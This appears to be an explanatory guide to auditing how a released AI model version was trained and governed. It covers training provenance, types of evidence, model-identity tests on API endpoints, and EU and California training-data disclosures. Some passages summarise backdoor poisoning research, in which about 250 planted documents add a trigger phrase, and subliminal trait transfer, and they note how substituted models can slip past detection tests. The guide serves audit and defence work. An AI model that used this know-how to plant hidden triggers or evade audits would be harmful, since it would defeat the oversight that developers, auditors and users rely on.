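# Auditing how a released AI model version was trained and governed

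## What there is to audit, and who can see it

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is essentially a large file of numbers called weights. A company (the developer) sets these numbers by training and offers the result to users under a product name. One name often covers several sets of weights over time, which together make up a model family. A model version is one fixed set of trained weights, together with the settings under which the developer offers it. Auditing how a version was made means establishing its training provenance (the data, the starting weights, the training steps and the choices behind them), as well as who made those choices and what they stood to gain. An outside auditor is anyone who attempts this without answering to the developer, from a member of the public to a regulator.

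Auditing how a model was trained and governed differs from most safety testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates evaluation, which measures the properties of a model or a company, from verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true. Questions of provenance mostly call for verification, and a model's behaviour is often poor evidence for answering them.

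### How a developer makes one version

Commercial developers publish little about their training, so the clearest example comes from a non-profit, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). It released the Olmo 3 family of models in late 2025, along with the training data, the code and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of training. The figures here are for Olmo 3 Think, a version with 32 billion weights that reasons in writing before it answers.

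The team started with 38.7 billion web documents. Removing exact copies cut that number by two thirds, and removing near-copies left about 9.7 billion. Software then sorted these into 24 topics and 20 quality grades. The developers dropped much of the low-graded text, repeated the highest-graded text up to seven times, and raised the share of science and software well above its level on the web. An auditor could therefore learn little from a list of sources alone about which text was used most in training.

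In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text, or token, across this body of data. Olmo 3 trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in about a month and a half, then on another 100 billion with a higher share of mathematics, code and worked reasoning. The team labeled more than half of this second batch as synthetic, and the batch included reasoning written by Google's Gemini and by QwQ, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

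Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. The Ai2 team first trained it on some 2.25 million example exchanges, many of them with answers from QwQ-32B or from DeepSeek R1, another Chinese model. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. The team then trained the model on pairs of answers so that it learned to favour the better one in each pair. They took the preferred answer from a large model in Alibaba's Qwen 3 family and the rejected one from a very small model in the same family, relying on the difference in ability rather than on human comparisons. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, called the reward signal, and shifts towards whatever scores well. A program checked Olmo 3's responses on tasks with checkable answers, and another language model graded its responses on the rest.

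Before training Olmo on other models' answers, Ai2 removed examples that mentioned other model developers, along with reasoning that contained many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. It also added a few hundred prompts about Olmo's own identity. Ai2 documented all of these steps, and none were deceptive. They matter to auditors because users can't rely on the finished model's answer about whose outputs it learned from, and another developer could take the same steps without documenting them.

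A version's behavior depends on more than its training. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues) distinguishes the model from the system around it, which includes the system prompt (standing instructions the developer places before the user's words) and any database the model consults. In its example, a model with no skill in cyberattacks might acquire some if its system prompt contained the manual for an attack tool. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) adds that filters may block or rewrite answers, and that developers often store the weights at lower numerical precision to save money, which changes the outputs while the name stays the same.

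### What an auditor asks about

It helps to separate four subjects, because the evidence for each tends to be in a different place. On data, an auditor might ask whether the developer trained this version on posts from a particular patients' forum. On training choices, they might ask whether the reward signal gave credit for users' approval, and how much. On incentives, they might ask whether the bonus of anyone who approved the release depended on its date. On governance, they might ask who approved the release and which known risks that person accepted.

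Incentives act on the people who design a model's training and decide when to stop it, unlike reward signals, which act on the model during training. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict in which companies pursue speed and market position while also judging whether their own systems are too risky to release, and safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their work or sign off early. No test of a model would detect this, so *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats governance records, such as who approved a deployment and which risks they waived, as evidence in their own right. The tools that engineers use to log training runs usually leave out approvals.

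### Who can see what

The public sees what the developer chooses or is legally required to publish: technical reports, model cards (short documents on a model's uses, tests and limits) and, in the European Union, a summary of training content. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

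A user of the API, the paid connection through which software sends requests to a model, can also send the version thousands of chosen inputs and measure the outputs. But the system prompt and the filters affect those outputs, so a refusal might come from the weights or from a filter the developer added recently.

Holders of open weights, which anyone can download, don't have that difficulty. They can run the model without the developer's instructions and examine its internal workings. They can also record exactly which file they tested by computing its hash, a short code that changes if the file changes. But they still lack a record of how the model was made. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) analysed sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. Fully open models, for which the data, code and checkpoints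 are also available, remain the exception, though Ai2 announced another week of such releases on 30 November 2026.

A contracted auditor works inside the company by agreement. Brundage and colleagues, who grade audits by how much the auditor must take on trust, propose that these auditors see training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and interview staff. The agreement is the weakness, because its terms are rarely public and the developer can influence when the work happens, what it covers and what the auditor may publish.

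Regulators and litigants depend less on the developer's consent. A regulator can demand whatever its statute allows, which may include documents and explanations from staff, but it may have to keep what it receives confidential. A litigant can ask a court to order disclosure, which may produce internal emails and sworn testimony that few companies would volunteer. Courts generally limit disclosure to what is relevant to the claim, and may allow only lawyers and experts to see sensitive material. Litigation also tends to begin after the harm, when the developer may already have withdrawn the version or lost the files.

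### Four kinds of evidence and three questions

Whatever the route, the material that an outside auditor obtains falls into four kinds.

| Kind | What it is | Example | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | What the developer says | A model card listing data sources | Omissions leave no trace |
| Record | What people or software wrote down at the time | A training log; a signed release approval | Gaps, or a link to the wrong version |
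| Test result | What an outsider measures | How often the model completes passages from a given book | Several histories may explain one result |
| Reproduction | What an outsider re-runs | Repeating a training step from a checkpoint | Needs data, code and computing power that few outsiders have |

A careful record of the wrong training run is worth less than a plain statement about the right one, so the order is not a simple ranking. Financial auditors have a more useful approach, set out in *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the PCAOB, the US board that oversees company auditors. Under this standard, the relevance of evidence depends partly on its timing and on whether the auditor designed the procedure to detect understatement or overstatement. Its reliability depends on its source, and knowledgeable sources independent of the company are generally more reliable than internal ones. Applied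 to AI models, this approach suggests three questions to ask about any piece of evidence.

An auditor needs to check that evidence concerns the exact version being audited, because results from one version can be badly wrong for another, even when the two share nearly all of their history. For example, Ai2 made Olmo 3.1 Think by continuing the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3 Think on the same set of tasks, from 750 steps to 2,300. The score rose from 47.6 to 68.1 on one test of following instructions, and from 68.8 to 83.6 on the team's safety tests.

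Suppose a developer lists twelve datasets and an auditor confirms that all twelve went into training. This rules out overstatement, but the developer may still have omitted a thirteenth dataset. To find it, the auditor has to start from records other than the list, such as invoices for purchased data or the storage system's access logs, and trace them to the missing dataset.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes model cards without outside checks as self-declared statements rather than verifiable evidence. It proposes a training platform that acts as a neutral third party and records the input files, settings and outputs during the run, so that the developer no longer writes its own record. The record covers only training on the platform, not earlier work on the data.

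### Why behaviour does not reveal history

Some methods let an auditor infer part of a model's history from the model itself, but they are limited because different histories can lead to much the same behaviour. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3.1 Think scored 96.2 on a standard set of mathematics problems and Qwen 3 32B scored 95.4; on a harder competition, they scored 80.6 and 80.8. Yet Ai2 trained Olmo on about one sixth as many tokens as were used for Qwen. The two models differ widely on some other tests, and their histories overlap, since Olmo was trained partly on Qwen models' answers. An auditor could not tell from the mathematics scores that the models were trained on such different amounts of data, or that Olmo had learned from Qwen models.

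The same training process can also produce different weights. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and large clusters of processors do not keep to a fixed order. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that someone who follows a published recipe exactly will ordinarily get slightly different weights. A mismatch therefore does not show that the recipe was false. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that a hash authenticates the file but not the process behind it, and that nobody can reconstruct provenance after the fact. If the record made at the time is missing, there may be no way to replace it.

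Two lines of research from 2025 suggest that even a very small omission from the record can matter. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and mixed a small number of harmful documents into the data. The documents were designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. One hundred documents were too few, but around 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted text made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

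An auditor is unlikely to find such documents by sampling. Drawing a million documents at random from a pool the size of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion would give about one chance in forty of finding even one of 250. Testing the model would not help much either, unless the auditor happened on the trigger. The finding has limits. Gibberish output is a crude effect, the pretraining experiments stopped at 13 billion weights, and in a related experiment further training on clean data slowly weakened the planted behaviour. Still, the finding establishes that the share of training data left undeclared is a poor guide to how much that data matters.

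In subliminal learning, a model can pick up a trait from training data that look innocent even to someone who reads all of them. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct one model to love a particular animal, such as owls, and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a second model on the rest. The second model often names the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

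Researchers dispute how far this extends to ordinary training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) regard the effect as fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, they found that it vanished when they trained all of the second model's weights rather than a small add-on (a LoRA), and that it usually faded when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training. Feng and colleagues also found almost no transfer with full training on a modest dataset. The model named the teacher's favourite, the cat, 3% of the time, against 87% with the smallest add-on. But transfer grew as they added distinct examples, and full training seemed to require far more data for transfer rather than to prevent it. Developers train on far more than a few thousand examples, so the fragility is arguably less reassuring than it first appears.

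The effect is strongest when both models start from the same base weights. Olmo 3 and QwQ have different bases, so this kind of transfer between them would probably be weak. The risk is greater when a developer uses an older version of a model to write training data for a new one and builds both on the same base. Even if an auditor reads such a dataset and finds nothing wrong, the auditor still needs to ask which model wrote it and what that model was built on.

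## Establishing which version is being audited

Evidence about data, training or approvals applies to a specific version of a model, so an auditor has to establish which version is being audited before collecting any. The product name often doesn't identify the version. On 29 January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many weights. Together AI recorded the switch in its public changelog, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that its tests detected the change from outside. A customer who kept using the old name and did not read the changelog would have attributed the new model's answers to the old one.

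### Names, snapshots and settings

One set of weights can also appear under several names. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) examined the catalogue of OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosting companies. The same weights appeared there as a rolling alias, a dated snapshot, a free tier and variants with different speed or reasoning settings. A rolling alias, whose name often ends in "latest", points to whichever version the provider currently offers. A dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, should stay the same. An auditor should request the snapshot where there is one, because a result obtained through an alias is evidence only about the version it pointed to that day.

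But a dated or numbered name is only a statement by the provider. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 endpoints, each an address where one company serves one model, for more than four months. Some endpoints return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, so the team sent the letter "x" every hour and watched for lasting shifts in those probabilities. They identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four companies about earlier shifts, two declined to give details and two did not reply. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, so some of the 37 may have involved no retraining.

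A model's settings can change while its weights stay fixed. Chauvin and Le Merrer's team recount three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the platform X with an altered system prompt. xAI and its staff blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. An auditor investigating Grok's answers on those days could have missed the cause even with a perfect record of its training. The system prompt and the dates on which it changed therefore belong in the description of the version.

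It also helps to save details about each answer along with its text. For each of about 326,000 responses, Bruckner recorded the time, the hosting company, the model name returned with the answer and the number of tokens billed. Without such details, an auditor who later learns of a switch can't tell which results came before it.

### Fixing the identity of open weights

When the weights can be downloaded, the auditor can identify the files themselves. A release usually includes the weights (often split across several files), a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which breaks text into tokens. The auditor should hash all of these files, because a change to the tokenizer or configuration can alter the model's behaviour without changing the hashes of the weight files.

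The Open Source Security Foundation's (OpenSSF) model signing format is a standard way to check that a model's files match those its publisher signed. As OpenSSF describes it, the software computes a hash of every file and lists the hashes in a manifest. The publisher then applies one digital signature to the whole manifest and stores the signature separately from the model. To check a download, the auditor recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and verifies the signature. The tool announced in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* also requires the auditor to enter the expected signer's identity and the service that vouches for it, because anyone can validly sign an altered model under their own name. NVIDIA signs each version of the models it hosts in its NGC Catalog.

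A valid signature proves that the files are the ones the signer signed but, like a hash, doesn't show who trained the model or on what data. Google (2025) described dataset signing and tamper-proof metadata as future plans, but even a signed list of datasets would only preserve what the developer stated. A hash mismatch is also hard to interpret by itself, because quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, changes the hash as completely as replacing the model would. A signature on a public file is no evidence that a hosting company uses that file to serve its API.

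### Comparing two endpoints

Asking a model behind an API to identify itself may not reveal its exact version. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four open-weight models. They usually gave the correct family name and developer, but were right about their size or precision less than 5% of the time. Even the family name became unreliable when a system prompt identified the model as Meta's Llama. The paper also tested classifiers trained to distinguish a model's text from that of its quantised copy, and these did no better than chance.

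Statistical tests work better because they compare many answers. Models choose their words partly at random, so two answers from the same version often differ, but the frequency of each answer should be stable. Suppose an auditor puts one yes-or-no question repeatedly to a trusted endpoint and to a suspect one, and wants to detect a move in "yes" from 50% to 60%. The auditor accepts a false alarm in 5% of tests on identical endpoints, and wants an 80% chance of catching a real shift of this size. The standard formula for the number of samples from each endpoint is:

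n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.6, the auditor needs about 385 samples from each endpoint. Smaller shifts require far more samples because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a move from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560. If a provider sends only a tenth of its requests to a substitute that answers "yes" 60% of the time, the overall frequency is 51%, and the auditor needs about 39,000. An auditor who ran such a test every day for a year would also expect about 18 false alarms from an endpoint that never changed.

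A single question wastes most of the information in a model's text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared whole passages instead. They counted the positions at which two passages have the same token and called this similarity k. For passages a and a′ from one endpoint and b and b′ from the other, they estimated:

MMD = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

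If both endpoints serve the same distribution, passages are as similar across endpoints as within each one, and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a larger value could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the passages between the two groups many times and recompute the value each time. With 25 prompts and about ten samples of each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions.

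In summer 2024 the team applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B endpoint differed from the released model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Liang co-founded Together AI, which passed every test. The paper discloses this connection, and the team released its code and data. The results describe services from more than two years ago, and the paper is now useful mainly as a baseline for later work.

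### What later tests found

Later teams found that the 2024 test produces both false negatives and false positives. Cai and colleagues reported that it detected quantisation in smaller models less than 20% of the time. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set up endpoints whose true models they knew. The test missed 18.67% of swaps and wrongly flagged 4.67% of endpoints serving the advertised model.

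False alarms become much more common when the provider adds a system prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, kept the weights of five small models fixed and changed only the system message. The 2024 test reported a difference in 10 of 15 comparisons, and a newer test based on ranks did so in 8. For three of the five models, a system message consisting of a single space was enough. The output had changed, but an auditor who took this as proof of different weights would have accused an honest provider. The problem is common in practice. Of 75 OpenRouter endpoints that the team scanned, 44% departed from the model's official prompt format. The team found this by comparing the provider's reported input token count with their own count for the same message. Any auditor can easily run that check before a larger test.

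Wang and colleagues' own method compares models by their actions instead of their wording. They offer the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and record which one it picks. Across 20 such situations with 50 samples each, they told apart all 630 pairs of different models and raised one false alarm in the 15 system-prompt comparisons. The method is weaker when a provider mixes models. An endpoint that sent half its requests to GPT-4o and half to the cheaper GPT-4o-mini passed as GPT-4o.

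*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this mixing. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and scores how surprising each returned answer would be if that model had written it. Honest differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method corrects for a common shift and then counts the answers whose scores still stand out. In simulated audits of 200 requests, a tenth of which went to a substitute model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. Across 26 ordinary honest endpoints, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%.

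Its worst results were for the swap that matters most when auditing versions, in which Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release at the same size, was substituted for the claimed Qwen3.8-27B. With ordinary user settings, the method caught the older release 69% of the time when the samples came from one hosting company, but never when they came from the developer's own platform. Sending a quarter of the requests to that platform raised the rate only to 7%. A pass is therefore weak evidence that an endpoint has not mixed in the previous version.

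How often sellers substitute one model for another depends heavily on the seller. Zhang and colleagues examined unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 where official access is blocked or expensive. They identified 17 such services, used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Answers from 11 endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised, and two endpoints sold as GPT-5 looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. On a test of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. An auditor who relies on published results should check which service the researchers used.

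More established hosts also differ from one another. Bruckner asked models for one-word answers, such as a random number or a colour, and compared how often each answer appeared. For 10 of 34 pairs of companies hosting the same model, the answers differed more than those of some pairs of different models. Updated weights or openly permitted quantisation could produce the same result, so Bruckner does not treat this as proof of fraud.

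All these comparisons need a trusted reference. If the weights are open, the auditor can run the model locally and use that as the reference. For a closed model, the only reference is normally the developer's own service. The auditor can compare a reseller's service with the developer's, but can check the developer's service only against answers it gave earlier, so it makes sense to collect those answers on the first day of an audit.

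The check can now be repeated every hour for an estimated $0.52 per endpoint per year. The method, from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, uses prompts for which the model's two most likely first words are almost equally probable. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally begins its answer the same way every time, but on these prompts it alternates between the two words, and even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie. They followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Stronger proof would need the provider's help. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes cryptographic schemes in which the provider commits to a compact record of the model's internal activity, which a checker can later use to detect a different model, prompt or precision.

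### When the law treats a changed model as new

Legal definitions draw the line between versions differently, which affects what documentation an auditor can expect. California's AB 2013, a law on disclosing training data, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*). It defines a substantial modification as a new version, release or other update to an AI system that "materially changes its functionality or performance", expressly including the results of retraining and fine-tuning (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, last updated January 2025). The definition sets no numerical threshold, and "other update" arguably covers a new system prompt if its effect is large enough.

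The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use computing power instead, and they treat the original developer differently from everyone else. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute, and those duties cover only the modification. Freshfields explains that if the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes one third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk, and one third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) adds that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold. A host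 that only quantises the weights would fall far below it.

The threshold does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that whatever the developer builds on its large pretraining run, before or after release, remains the same model. Olmo 3.1 Think, for example, follows instructions much better than Olmo 3 Think. That gain would probably count as a material change under the Californian definition, but the two versions would be one model under the European guidelines.

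## Reading what the developer has published

Once an auditor knows which version to examine, the easiest evidence to get is what the developer has already published about it. That usually means a system card, sometimes a technical report, and two legally required documents, the EU's public training summary and California's training data disclosure. All of these are the developer's own statements, so the auditor reads them mainly for claims that someone else could confirm or contradict.

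System cards are long model cards devoted mostly to safety tests, and they tend to contain little about training data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the description of training data in Anthropic's card for Claude 4, which lists public web pages up to March 2025, non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data Anthropic generated itself. The quoted passage names no dataset. A technical report can give much more detail, as Ai2's report on Olmo 3 did, but few commercial developers publish one that detailed.

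The legally required documents can be hard to find. OpenAI links its EU summaries from a general help page about the AI Act, so an auditor should search a developer's legal and help pages as well as the model's page. The auditor should also save a dated copy of each document, with its hash, because developers revise them. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and changed the section on alignment six days later. The card's change log records the edit, but without such a log, an auditor would need a saved copy to detect it.

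### The EU template, field by field

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including one with open weights, to publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary covers every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, but not documents that a model only retrieves while answering.

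The summary's opening fields give the version's name, its release date in the EU and any general-purpose model that the developer modified to make it. An outsider can easily check the date and find the earlier model's own summary. Outsiders often need that summary too, because a developer that builds a new version on a model already on the market may describe only the additional data.

The developer then ticks a size band for each kind of data. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The middle band spans a factor of 10,000, so Olmo 3, at about 5.5 trillion tokens, would fall in the same band as a model trained on a thousandth as much text. The Commission does not ask for the mix of sources, so the form would not reveal repetition like Ai2's. The developer must also give the latest date on which it collected data. If a model without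 a search tool reliably answers questions about later events, that date is wrong.

Named datasets are the most useful part of the form, because anyone can download a public dataset and search it for a particular text, though finding the text there does not prove that it survived the developer's filtering. But developers have to name only "large" public datasets, meaning those that supply more than 3% of the public data of their kind. A developer that used 5 trillion tokens of public text can therefore leave a dataset of 150 billion tokens unnamed. The threshold does give readers one way to check for omissions. A developer that reports using public datasets but names none is implying that it used at least 34, because fewer datasets could not add up to 100% if each supplied 3% or less.

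The Commission asks for much less about private data. The developer answers yes or no to whether it licensed datasets from rights holders, and ticks the kinds of data involved. A "no" is easier to disprove than a "yes", since a publisher may have announced a deal. The developer must name other private datasets only if they are already publicly known.

For pages the developer collected itself, the form requires the crawler's name, its behaviour, the collection period and a description of the sites. A website's owner can search the server's logs for that name and see whether the crawler obeyed robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers should not access. The developer must also list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, or, for smaller companies, the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. An auditor can quickly check that list for a major site, but a small patients' forum could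 easily be missing from it even if it was scraped. For unlisted sites, the European Commission recommends that developers tell anyone with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they scraped a given domain. Developers may refuse, but asking takes little effort and the auditor can record the refusal.

The developer answers yes or no to whether it trained on users' conversations with the model and whether it trained on user data from its other products. An outsider can compare the answers with the privacy policy in force at the time, but not with the data. Under synthetic data, the developer must name any model on the market whose outputs it used for training, including through distillation or AI feedback. For example, Olmo 3 was trained partly on answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which are the kind of model to list here. The developer need not report models that only cleaned or labelled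 data. The remaining fields cover other data sources, such as work by human labellers, and how the developer respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content.

A model released in the EU on or after 2 August 2025 needs its summary by the day of release. Models released earlier have until 2 August 2027, so until then a missing summary is evidence of a breach only for the newer models. Developers of the earlier models may also leave gaps in the summary if they state them and explain that the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve. According to the European Commission, developers that continue training a model on new data must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Enforcement by the Commission's AI Office began on 2 August 2026, but the office does not check whether a developer used particular works.

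### One summary, line by line

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates from 2 September 2026, the day before the model's release. The table summarizes its main answers.

| Field | OpenAI's answer | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Versions covered | GPT-6 Astra and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle" | No |
| Parent model | None | Partly, by testing for lineage |
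| EU release date | 3 September 2026 | Yes |
| Size | Top band for text, images, audio and video | No |
| Latest data | "some data collected no later than 6 August 2026" | No, as "some" leaves the rest open |
| Large public datasets | Text from Common Crawl | Partly, as no release is named |
| Licensed data | "Other" | No |
| Other private datasets | Yes, none named | No |
| Crawler | GPTBot, designed to respect robots.txt | Yes, by site owners |
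| Crawling period | About March 2013 to May 2026 | Partly |
| Main domains | Categories, such as patent repositories and government resources | No |
| User data | None from this model; some from other products | No |
| Synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed models | Partly, for the named models |
| Other sources | Data made by OpenAI, its vendors and professionals | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatory | Yes |
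| Illegal content | Measures that "may include" filters and classifiers | No |

An outsider can fully check three of these sixteen answers, and none of the three identifies anything the model learned from. A visit from GPTBot shows that OpenAI could have collected a page, but not that the page reached the training data.

Common Crawl, the only dataset OpenAI named, is a public web archive published in periodic releases. Because OpenAI did not name the releases it used, an auditor can't look up whether they contained a particular page. OpenAI also ticked images, audio and video under public datasets without naming a large dataset for any of them. By the arithmetic above, it either used at least 34 public datasets of each kind or left out a large one. OpenAI noted that it used audio and video partly as transcripts, which it could have counted as text. That may partly explain why it named no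 large audio or video dataset, but it doesn't explain the images.

The crawling period is also odd. The field covers only pages that a developer or its agents collected, yet OpenAI gives a start date of March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's California disclosure dates the start of its data collection to around 2018. OpenAI may have included older material from other crawlers, which belongs elsewhere on the form, or may have given the dates of the pages themselves. An auditor should ask the company to explain the discrepancy.

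Other answers are narrower or less definite than they look. OpenAI answered "no" to training on conversations with the model, as expected for a model that had not yet been released, but listed ChatGPT and Codex among the other products whose user data it "may" use. The Commission's form offers only yes and no on licensing. OpenAI added a third box and explained that its partnerships "may include" access to non-public content. It also reported using third-party models to generate synthetic data but named none, although the form requires the names of any models that are on the market.

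The first row of the table causes the most trouble for anyone auditing a particular version. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page from the benchmarking service Artificial Analysis, already lists GPT-6.2 Astra as the newer release. The September summary apparently covers that model too, but it can't describe data OpenAI gathered later.

### How other developers compare

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries. Its *Methodology* sets out 242 questions about the form and how the developer published it, each weighted from 1 to 25 by how important the researchers consider it. The answers produce two grades. Transparency combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. Usefulness combines accessibility and comprehension, and is meant to show whether readers could act on the information. An A+ requires a score of at least 95%, and anything below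 25% is an F.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries in January 2026. More appeared around the start of enforcement. For example, the first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. It also listed 46 models that appeared to need a summary but for which the researchers could find none.

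| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Eleven of the 64 earned a B+ or better for usefulness. Most came from small companies and public or open-source projects; Adobe is the largest company among them.

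The AI Accountability Lab assumes that a summary's answers are correct unless something in the summary contradicts them, so an A+ means that the document is clear enough to check, not that anyone has verified its contents. The scores for individual sections are more useful to an auditor than the overall grade. The Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) gives OpenAI's summary 93% for transparency on synthetic and other data but only 35% on private datasets. It gives the section on public datasets 8% for usefulness.

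The count of missing summaries is also provisional. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, and the AI Accountability Lab acknowledges that a model built on Luna might not need its own. Other cases, such as Claude Opus 4.1, look simpler. Anthropic released that model on 5 August 2025, three days after the duty took effect, and the Lab's *Claude Opus 4.1* records no summary for it.

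Other developers' summaries share many of the faults in OpenAI's. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that researchers found some summaries only after following several links or stumbling on a dedicated page. Google used one document for a family of models despite significant differences in how it trained them, whereas Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries, which often revealed important differences between models. Most developers named Common Crawl without saying which release they used. None listed the specific websites they crawled, and Mistral did not even name its crawler. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content, which leaves readers unsure whether it used them for the model in question.

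### California's twelve topics and xAI's challenge

AB 2013, the Californian law mentioned earlier, is a second source, and its reach goes further back. It covers systems released since 1 January 2022, including many for which no EU summary is due until August 2027. Popular AI lists what developers must disclose. The twelve topics are:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the data serve the system's purpose
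- the number of data points, which may be a range
- the types of data
- whether intellectual property rights protect any of it
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information
- any cleaning or processing, and the reason for it
- when the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used the data
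- whether it used synthetic data

The questions about purpose, reasons for processing and first use go beyond the EU form. But the law has no equivalent of the EU's domain list and requires only a "high-level summary". Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that the law does not specify how detailed that summary must be. OpenAI's disclosure describes broad groups of data across all its systems, so an auditor can use it to spot inconsistencies, as with the 2018 date, but can learn little from it about any one version.

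xAI sued in December 2025 to stop California from enforcing the law against it. The company argues that its choice of training data is a trade secret, and that forced publication takes its property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires. It also argues that the law is too vague and compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. Even a partial account of its sources, in its view, could show rivals what data to collect.

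California replies that it wants only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the state calling the disclosures "classic commercial speech", factual information that helps consumers choose between models. US courts generally give governments more room to require such disclosures than to compel other speech. xAI counters that the only interest California offered in the lower court was "consumer curiosity", which xAI considers insufficient, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026).

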